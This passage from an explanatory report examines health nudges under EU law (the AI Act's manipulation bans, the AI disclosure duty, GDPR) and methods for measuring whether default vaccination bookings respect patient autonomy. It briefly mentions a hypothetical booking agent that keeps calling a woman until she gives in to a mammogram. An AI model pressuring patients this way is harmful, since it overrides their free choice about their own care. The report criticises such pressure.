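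Hand exercises after a stroke, and honest reminders to do them, fit this description well. Explicit consent is only an example in the recital, so a hospital may not need it for every reminder. But the recital protects treatment, and a message that fills appointment slots or promotes a product is not treatment just because it goes to a patient. Consent to daily exercises with reminders also would not cover software that learns what frightens a patient.

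The same recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29* page, also uses the word "nudging" to describe deceiving people into decisions that impair their autonomy. A developer therefore cannot rely on the label "nudge" to keep a message outside the ban.

### The duty to disclose an AI, and what is in force

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers, which it calls "providers", to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act calls a hospital that uses such a system a "deployer". The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Unlike California's law on AI messages, it does not exempt scheduling, so it would cover an agent that only books mammograms.

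This duty does not cover the system's aim or who profits from it. It is unclear whether the duty applies to a one-way text that a learning algorithm picks from a library, as in the Boston diabetes trial, since the patient may not be interacting with the software in the usual sense.

The latest amendments to the Act, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. They did not change the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, but these newer bans do not concern nudging.

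The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI, which for medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. A chatbot in Class IIa or above counts as high-risk, so its developer will have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. Chatbots already in use by that date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Until these rules apply, the Medical Device Regulation, the two bans and the duty to disclose an AI still protect patients.

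### Using data without consent

Marsfeldt and colleagues consider explicit consent the most suitable legal basis for a commercial health chatbot to process personal data, and often the only reliable one. A public hospital may have other options, because the GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a public task or for providing healthcare, depending on national law. Such a hospital can therefore often use a patient's records to send her reminders without asking permission. Under the GDPR, consent is a doubtful basis when a public authority asks for it, because someone who depends on that authority may not feel free to refuse.

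That gives the hospital a right to use her data, but it does not mean she has agreed to the nudges or the treatment. If the hospital asks for her consent but would use her data without it, it misleads her, much as the Colorado information sheet may have misled patients about what their permission was for. The hospital would be more honest if it told her that it will use her records for her care and asked separately whether she wants encouragement from the chatbot. Where the hospital relies on its public task, she can still object to the use of her data, and the hospital then needs compelling grounds to continue.

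The chatbot's text box complicates this, because patients may type in symptoms that nobody asked about. Even storing such a message counts as processing health data, and using it to tailor advice can turn the chatbot into a medical device. These rules may change. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that GDPR amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendments took effect.

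### Ordinary nudges outside the bans

Many of the nudges that hospitals and health authorities use would fall outside the bans because they involve no AI. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that even a chatbot falls outside the AI Act if it only follows if-then rules. The same applies to a vaccination appointment that ordinary software books by default, the £160 text and a fixed refill reminder. The bans also wouldn't cover a false warning that a vaccine was about to run out if a person wrote it and ordinary software sent it, though it might break other laws.

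Other laws apply to some nudges that the AI Act does not restrict. EU medicines law restricts the promotion of prescription drugs to the public, which could be an obstacle to coupons like those in Mississippi. Consumer law bans hidden or misleading commercial influence.

The bans still allow a system that does use AI to send reminders, praise a patient for her exercises, offer a convenient appointment or make truthful suggestions based on her own goals. They probably also allow tactics that are harder to defend, such as the mammogram agent's question about mornings or afternoons, since a booking the patient can cancel is unlikely to do her significant harm. The skills course in the suicide-prevention trial may have caused serious harm, but it did not use manipulative techniques, so the first ban would not have applied even if an AI had delivered it. Neither ban is likely to help a woman who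 has a mammogram she did not want because an agent kept calling until she gave in.

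## How effects on patients' autonomy are assessed

A provider's records can show that a woman had a mammogram after an agent called, but not whether she went because it kept calling or was glad of the call, so assessing her autonomy takes other evidence. Researchers can infer preferences from what people choose under different defaults, check whether a patient's choice fits her knowledge and attitude, or ask her how free she felt. The provider or an ethics committee can also examine the design before launch.

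Flu-shot appointments booked without asking are a convenient case for testing all of these methods because the figures are simple. In Chapman and colleagues' 2010 trial, 45% of employees got the shot when an appointment was already booked for them (opt-out), compared with 33% when they had to book their own (opt-in).

### What choices under two defaults reveal

If the booked appointment deterred nobody, then 33 in every 100 people accept the shot under either arrangement, 55 refuse it under either, and the remaining 12 follow the default.

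Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start from the idea that someone who goes against a default is not following it. A person who books a shot when none is booked for her wants one, and a person who skips a booked shot does not. The people who would choose the same way under both defaults are "consistent", and the share of them who want the shot is:

33 / (33 + 55) = 37.5%

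Each person faced only one of the two defaults, so nobody knows which individuals are consistent, but the calculation works without this information. It does not cover the 12 followers, who would accept either default, so their choices do not show whether they wanted the shot. If they resemble the consistent group, 37.5% of them (4.5 of the 12) wanted it and 7.5 did not, so opt-in would have suited more of them than opt-out. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all 12 may have wanted it.

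Even the 37.5% depends on four other assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail for the flu shot |
|---|---|
| The default does not change what people want | Someone takes the booking as medical advice and now wants the shot |
| What people want has nothing to do with which default they face | A clinic books only for patients it expects to be pleased (random assignment prevents this) |
| People who choose the same way under both defaults want what they choose | Someone wants the shot but can never leave work during clinic hours |
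| The default moves people in one direction only | Someone who would have booked a shot resents being booked for one, and stays away |

If 5 people in 100 react against the booking, the same trial results mean that 28 accept regardless, 50 refuse regardless and 17 follow the default. The share of consistent people who want the shot falls only slightly, to about 36%. But if researchers cannot put an upper limit on how many people react against the booking, the share of the whole group who want the shot could be anything from 0 to 78%. If they assume that nobody does, it lies between 33% and 45%.

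Goldin and Reck's method is also harder to apply to flu shots because patients have to attend the appointment. In the pension plans they study, an employee who does nothing ends up with the default, whereas a patient who does nothing about a booked flu shot ends up without one. The 55 who "refuse" therefore include people who forgot, never opened the letter or had the shot at a pharmacy. If 20 of the 55 are such people, the consistent group shrinks to 68, of whom 48.5% want the shot, and the estimated number of followers who want it rises from 4.5 to 5.8. Cancelling an appointment doesn't always mean refusing the shot either. The figures from the later New Jersey trial imply that about 17 of the 131 patients who cancelled had a flu shot at the practice anyway.

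However, the 12 followers not only left the box ticked but also went to the clinic and had an injection, which suggests that many of them were willing. The calculation leaves this out, so it may make the default look worse than it is.

### Whether followers resemble everyone else

Goldin and Reck used records from a large American health care and insurance firm to examine the assumption about followers. When the firm switched its pension plan from opt-in to opt-out, enrolment among new employees rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. By the same calculation, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted the pension. But in groups where more employees followed the default, a smaller share of the consistent employees wanted to enrol. This suggests that followers were less likely to want the pension than consistent employees were.

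The researchers then estimated the followers' preferences in two ways. Matching them with consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay gave an estimate of 70.9% in favour of enrolling. The second estimate was lower, at 56.1%, because it assumed that people follow a default when they have little to gain by departing from it. Such people are close to indifferent, so their preferences divide more evenly.

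For the flu shot, the idea of low stakes gives a less gloomy result than simple resemblance. If departing from the default is equally troublesome for everyone, and the value people place on the shot follows a bell curve, then about 5.9 of the 12 followers wanted it and 6.1 did not, so neither default is clearly better for them. It may also be wrong to look for a hidden preference in every follower, because some people have no settled view about a flu shot. Goldin and Reck accept that, on this view, the analysis should stop at the consistent group.

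A provider can learn more by changing how easy it is to depart from the default. Suppose it repeats the trial with letters that let people book or cancel by replying with one word, and acceptance is now 36% under opt-in and 41% under opt-out. The number of followers has fallen from 12 to 5. Of the 7 who now decide for themselves, 3 accept under either default and 4 refuse under either, so the provider has learned from their choices, rather than assumed, that 3 of them wanted the shot. The preferences of the other 5 remain unknown, and the method fails if the easier reply changes what people want as well as what they do.

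*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) uses the speed of people's answers to estimate how many really prefer to refuse. People tend to decide faster when they care more, so someone who is indifferent should take about as long to refuse under opt-in as to accept under opt-out. The researchers find the moment when the share who have refused under opt-in equals the share who have not yet accepted under opt-out, and use that share as their estimate.

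The researchers tested this on an earlier online experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would take a Covid-19 vaccination appointment. They could check their estimate against the experiment's neutral version, which had no default.

| Version or method | Share choosing to stay unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Opt-in | 34.2% |
| Opt-out | 30.3% |
| Neutral version | 33.5% |
| Estimate from response times | 33.8% |
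| Estimate from Goldin and Reck's formula | 31.5% |

Based on the neutral version, about 82% of the people who followed the default preferred to stay unvaccinated, so opt-in suited them better. Response times led to the same conclusion, but Goldin and Reck's formula pointed to opt-out.

This is only weak evidence against assuming that followers resemble everyone else. The default changed the choices of only 3.9% of people, and with about 200 in each group, a gap that size could be due to chance. When Benkert and colleagues redrew the opt-in and opt-out samples 5,000 times, the neutral result fell between the opt-in and opt-out results in only 2,743 of the redraws. Using response times identified the better default in 65.8% of those cases, and using the formula did so in 33.8%. Participants also only stated an intention and did not have to turn up.

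Response times would be harder to interpret in real outreach. A patient may answer a text quickly because she was already holding her phone, or slowly because she was at work. A provider that timed replies to check whether it was respecting patients' wishes would also be collecting another kind of data about them.

### Whether a choice fits the patient's own view

A simpler method is to ask patients what they think of the vaccine and compare their answers with what they do. Screening researchers have a standard questionnaire for this, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Marteau and colleagues published in 2001. A choice counts as informed if the patient knows enough about the test and her behaviour matches her attitude to it.

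*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) describes how to score informed choice. Patients answer eight multiple-choice questions, and more than four correct answers count as good knowledge. They also rate the medical test on four seven-point items, for a total of 4 to 28, and a total above 22 counts as a positive attitude. The researchers then record whether the patient had the test. A provider could adapt this to flu shots by writing new questions about topics such as side effects and how well the vaccine works.

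A hypothetical 61-year-old woman gets a letter with a booked flu shot appointment. She answers six of the eight knowledge questions correctly. She rates the shot 3 out of 7 on each of the four attitude items, for a total of 12, but goes to the appointment anyway. The measure does not count this as an informed choice because, although she knew enough, she acted against her own attitude. If she had stayed at home, the measure would have counted that as an informed refusal.

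| Patient | Knowledge | Attitude | Had the shot | Informed choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman of 61 | 6 of 8 | 12 | Yes | No, she acted against her attitude |
| Informed refuser | 6 of 8 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Willing and informed | 7 of 8 | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| Willing but uninformed | 3 of 8 | 26 | Yes | No, she knew too little |
| Mildly in favour | 6 of 8 | 19 | Yes | No, although she leaned towards the shot |

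The key measure for a default is how many patients, like the woman of 61, have the shot despite a negative attitude towards it. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people do so under opt-in and 6 do under opt-out. Then 4 of the 12 additional vaccinations went against the person's own view. This would be better evidence than the estimate of 7.5 unwilling followers, because it would be based on attitudes the followers reported themselves.

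The measure's best-known weakness is its cut-off, which counts the last patient in the table as an opponent even though her score of 19 is above the scale's midpoint of 16. The Dutch study *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan* counts scores above 14 out of 20 as positive and scores below 10 as negative, which leaves a middle group. *Impact on informed choice of offering antenatal sickle cell and thalassaemia screening* requires more than five correct answers out of ten and calls this a pragmatic decision, since "there is no absolute standard of good knowledge". A Danish bowel-screening trial, *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, avoids the problem by keeping knowledge and attitude as continuous scores.

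The attitude questions can also misclassify people. One of the Dutch items is about whether the scan is frightening. On a similar item about flu vaccination, a patient who dreads needles but firmly wants protection could get a low score. The provider would then wrongly count her vaccination as a sign that the default had overridden her wishes.

When the provider asks about attitudes can also affect the results. Patients asked after the appointment may have talked themselves into approving of what they did. Asking beforehand may prompt patients to think about a decision they would otherwise have left to the default. To check for this, the provider can ask a random part of each group beforehand and compare their attendance with that of patients it did not ask.

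A choice that matches a patient's attitude is not necessarily free. The questionnaire does not measure whether the patient deliberated, and the Dutch researchers added questions on deliberation for this or a similar reason. It also does not measure whether she could have refused. *Developing a measure of informed choice in cancer screening*, a University of Edinburgh thesis, points out that some people may feel they have no choice but to be screened, even though they would rather refuse. A patient with a positive attitude to screening who thought it was compulsory could still be classed as having made an informed choice.

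Despite these flaws, the measure covers whether choices match patients' values, which most research leaves out. Sprosen and colleagues summarise a review of 86 trials of decision aids, which are tools that help patients choose between options. Knowledge was measured in 60 of the trials, but only 13 measured whether the choice matched the patient's values. In a later review of 49 trials, 36 measured knowledge and 12 measured the match with values. Knowledge is easier to test, but a well-informed patient can still get a flu shot only because someone booked the appointment.

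### Asking patients how free they felt

Attendance and attitude scores cannot show that a patient felt pressured, so researchers have to ask patients directly. They seldom ask even when people consent to research, where voluntariness is a formal requirement. In one review that Sprosen and colleagues include, 156 of 179 questionnaire items concerned knowledge or understanding, and nine concerned voluntariness.

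The most common scales measure patients' uncertainty or satisfaction rather than their autonomy. The Decisional Conflict Scale has 16 items and runs from 0 to 100, with scores below 25 indicating little uncertainty and scores above 37.5 indicating more. A patient who accepts an appointment booked for her by default might score close to zero because she never thought about the decision. Satisfaction scales have the same problem, since a patient can be pleased with a decision that somebody else largely made.

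People are also unreliable judges of how well informed they are. In the Edinburgh thesis, how informed people felt depended strongly on their attitude to screening, not on what they knew about its risks and benefits. If feelings of freedom work the same way, people who like vaccines will say they chose freely no matter how the provider steered them, and people who dislike vaccines will complain about a harmless letter.

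Experiments on nudges show that people's reports of their own autonomy are hard to interpret. In the Dutch survey by de Ridder and colleagues, people who had made up their minds felt more autonomous than those who were undecided, whether or not they were nudged. A provider that sent letters encouraging vaccination and then compared vaccinated with unvaccinated patients could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the letters. To measure that effect, it has to compare randomly assigned groups.

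People cannot object to an influence they have not noticed. Many of Paunov and colleagues' participants noticed the preselected option but could not identify its purpose. Someone in that position may sincerely report that nothing influenced her. Although her answer is good evidence of how she felt, it is poor evidence of whether the default affected her choice.

One remedy is to adapt the approach of the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which researchers use in clinical trials. It has 20 questions that test what participants understand and 14 that measure how well they think they understand it. A questionnaire on autonomy could likewise measure patients' knowledge and feelings separately. Researchers could ask patients whether they were allowed to cancel, how to do it and whether cancelling would have affected their care. Patients could then rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree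 with statements such as "I decided for myself whether to have the shot" and "I felt I had to come". The factual questions would identify patients who felt free but did not know they could cancel, and who would appear content on an ordinary survey.

The provider could also ask people to rate "I decided for myself" again after explaining the default. Suppose that people with booked appointments give it an average of 6.2 at first, and 5.1 after reading that the provider booked for them because more people come that way. Any explanation of how a letter works might make people a little suspicious, so people who got an ordinary invitation should also rate the statement before and after reading an explanation of theirs. If their average falls only from 6.3 to 6.0, about 0.8 of the 1.1-point drop comes from learning about the default.

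A drop that large would mean that many patients accepted the appointment on terms they disliked once they understood them. If there were no drop, that would be reassuring, but only about people who read the explanation and thought about it. Disapproval may not appear until people do so, as in the G7 survey about boosters.

### Reviewing a programme before launch

All of these methods need patients who have already received the letter, but a review beforehand can prevent a bad letter from being sent. Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, looked for ethical criteria in 23 studies. Autonomy appeared in 22, informed consent and transparency in four, fairness in two and the risk of harm in one.

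These counts deserve little weight. The paper states in one place that its search covered English and Chinese publications and in another that it included only English ones, and its list of countries does not match its table of studies. Most of the 23 studies were conceptual and cannot show which safeguards work. But the criteria make sense regardless of the counts. A nudge should be transparent, leave room for deliberation, exert no more influence than its purpose justifies, serve patients' long-term welfare and offer a meaningful way to opt out. Shang and colleagues also recommend independent oversight, checks on how the nudge affects different groups, and "sunset clauses" for powerful defaults.

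A sunset clause would suit the flu appointments well, because it would require the provider to stop booking them after one season unless somebody reviewed the results and decided to continue. Without one, a default in booking software tends to stay because nobody has a reason to switch it off.

The behavioural scientists Leonhard Lades and Liam Delaney turned similar concerns into a checklist called FORGOOD, which stands for fairness, openness, respect, goals, opinions, options and delegation. Respect covers autonomy directly, along with dignity, freedom of choice and privacy. Options concerns whether a better policy exists. For flu shots, for example, an evening walk-in clinic might save patients as much effort as a booked slot. Delegation concerns whether the people doing the nudging have the right and the ability to do it.

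In England, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, worked with the NHS AI Lab on an algorithmic impact assessment, published in 2022, for developers who want access to a national collection of medical images. The developer first describes how its system could help or harm people. Patients and members of the public then discuss the project in a workshop, and the developer revises the assessment before a committee decides on access. The workshop is the most useful part for autonomy because people the system might affect can raise objections the developer had not considered.

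The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment has no separate heading for autonomy, so a hospital would have to cover it under rights such as human dignity and free and informed consent to medical treatment.

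| Review | Who carries it out | What it would ask about the flu appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues' criteria | Policymakers and ethics committees, voluntarily | Does the letter explain why the provider booked, and can patients easily decline? |
| FORGOOD | Whoever designs the nudge, voluntarily | Does the default respect patients' freedom to choose, and would they accept it? |
| NHS algorithmic impact assessment | Developers who want the medical images | What would patients in the workshop object to? |
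| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies and providers of public services that use certain high-risk AI | Whom could the default harm, and how could they complain? |

None of these is compulsory for a clinic that books flu shots with ordinary software. The duty under the AI Act covers a list of sensitive uses, such as deciding eligibility for public healthcare or sorting emergency patients by urgency. It excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it may not apply even to the stroke chatbot. Providers would have to volunteer for a review, and those that most need one may be the least likely to do so.

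A voluntary review also depends on who fills in the form. A manager who has already bought the system can answer "yes" to every question about respect. Answers are more useful if an outsider can check them. For example, "a patient can cancel by replying NO, and a tester did it in 20 seconds" is easier to verify than "patients can opt out". Software designers also need prompting to consider autonomy. Santilli and colleagues' list of eleven qualities for judging a digital nudge includes effectiveness, transparency, intrusiveness and trustworthiness, but not autonomy.

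### Figures that mislead

A low opt-out rate doesn't show that patients approve, though of the figures providers already have, it is the one they may be most tempted to use in place of all this work. If 6% of patients decline, some of the other 94% may never have read the letter, as with the unreturned forms in Colorado.

A provider can interpret its opt-out rate better if it phones a sample of the people who stayed in. Suppose that it writes to 1,000 people and 60 opt out. It then calls 100 of the other 940 and finds that only 40 remember the letter and know how to refuse. If those 100 are typical, about 376 of the 940 knowingly stayed in. The opt-out rate among people who knew they had a choice was therefore 60 out of 436, or nearly 14%, rather than 6%. The remaining 564 people neither approved nor disapproved. A fall in the opt-out rate can even be a bad sign, if the cause is that the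 provider moved the instructions for refusing to the back of the letter.

Surveys with few replies are also weak evidence. In the Colorado survey, 28 of the 100 people who replied had found the messages confusing, but the researchers had approached 1,526. The true figure could be anywhere from about 2%, if nobody else was confused, to about 95%, if everybody else was, though neither extreme is likely. Even a careful study can lose many people. In the antenatal screening trial, 993 eligible women agreed to let the researchers contact them, but the main analysis included 464. People who dislike unrequested contact are presumably the most likely to ignore a questionnaire about it, so their absence tends to make the programme look better than it is.

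An average can also hide poor results among the patients who most need protection. In a hypothetical flu programme, 900 patients read English well and 100 read little English, and one in five in each group wants to decline. Of the patients who want to decline, 171 of the 180 who read English well succeed, but only 6 of the 20 who read little English do. The overall success rate is 88.5% (177 of 200), so the provider concludes that refusing is easy, even though 70% of those who read little English fail.

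A default can suit most people but be wrong for an identifiable minority. In Goldin and Reck's pension data, most employees seemed to want to enrol, but those who would probably leave the firm within two years were less likely to want to. They had good reason, since they could keep the employer's contributions only after two years. The equivalent for flu shots might be patients who always go to their own pharmacy, or who have had a bad reaction before. The provider can look for such groups in its records and exclude them from the default.

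### What to measure, and when to stop

A provider does not need every method described here. If it books vaccination appointments for patients by default, a reasonable minimum starts with randomly assigning patients to either a booked appointment or an ordinary invitation. Without this comparison, the provider cannot know how many people's behaviour the default changed, and every other figure is hard to interpret.

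The provider should then phone a random sample of both groups and ask, in their own language, whether they knew about the appointment or invitation, whether they wanted the shot, whether they knew how to say no, and whether anything made them feel they had to come. Phoning costs more than a text survey, but 200 answers from 250 people are better evidence than 1,000 from 15,000. The provider should report results separately for groups that may find refusing harder, such as people with little English, people with memory problems and people with no other clinic nearby. Someone from outside the booking team should also try to cancel an appointment by every route the letter offers, and time each attempt.

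The most important result is the number of people who had the shot unwillingly because they thought they had to. This number can look small as a share of everyone who attended. Suppose the default raises attendance from 330 to 450 per 1,000 people. Then suppose 5% of those who came under the default say they came unwillingly because they believed it was compulsory, compared with 1% of those who came after an ordinary invitation. That is about 22 people instead of 3. The 19 additional people are only 4% of everyone who attended under the default, but they are about one in six of the 120 whom the default brought in.

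The provider should stop the programme if it finds a clear excess of this kind, overall or in any one group, however many vaccinations the programme has produced. It could then try the default again on a small number of people, with a letter that puts the right to refuse first, and ask them the same questions. If people still come because they think they must, the provider should go back to ordinary invitations.

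To reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 1%, a provider needs to interview about 280 attendees in each group, and as many again for every subgroup it wants to check. A large health system can do this, but a small practice would have to pool its results with other practices. Any practice can, however, have the nurse ask each patient before the injection, "Did you want this today, or did you feel you had to come?" A patient who felt she had to come can then still decline it.
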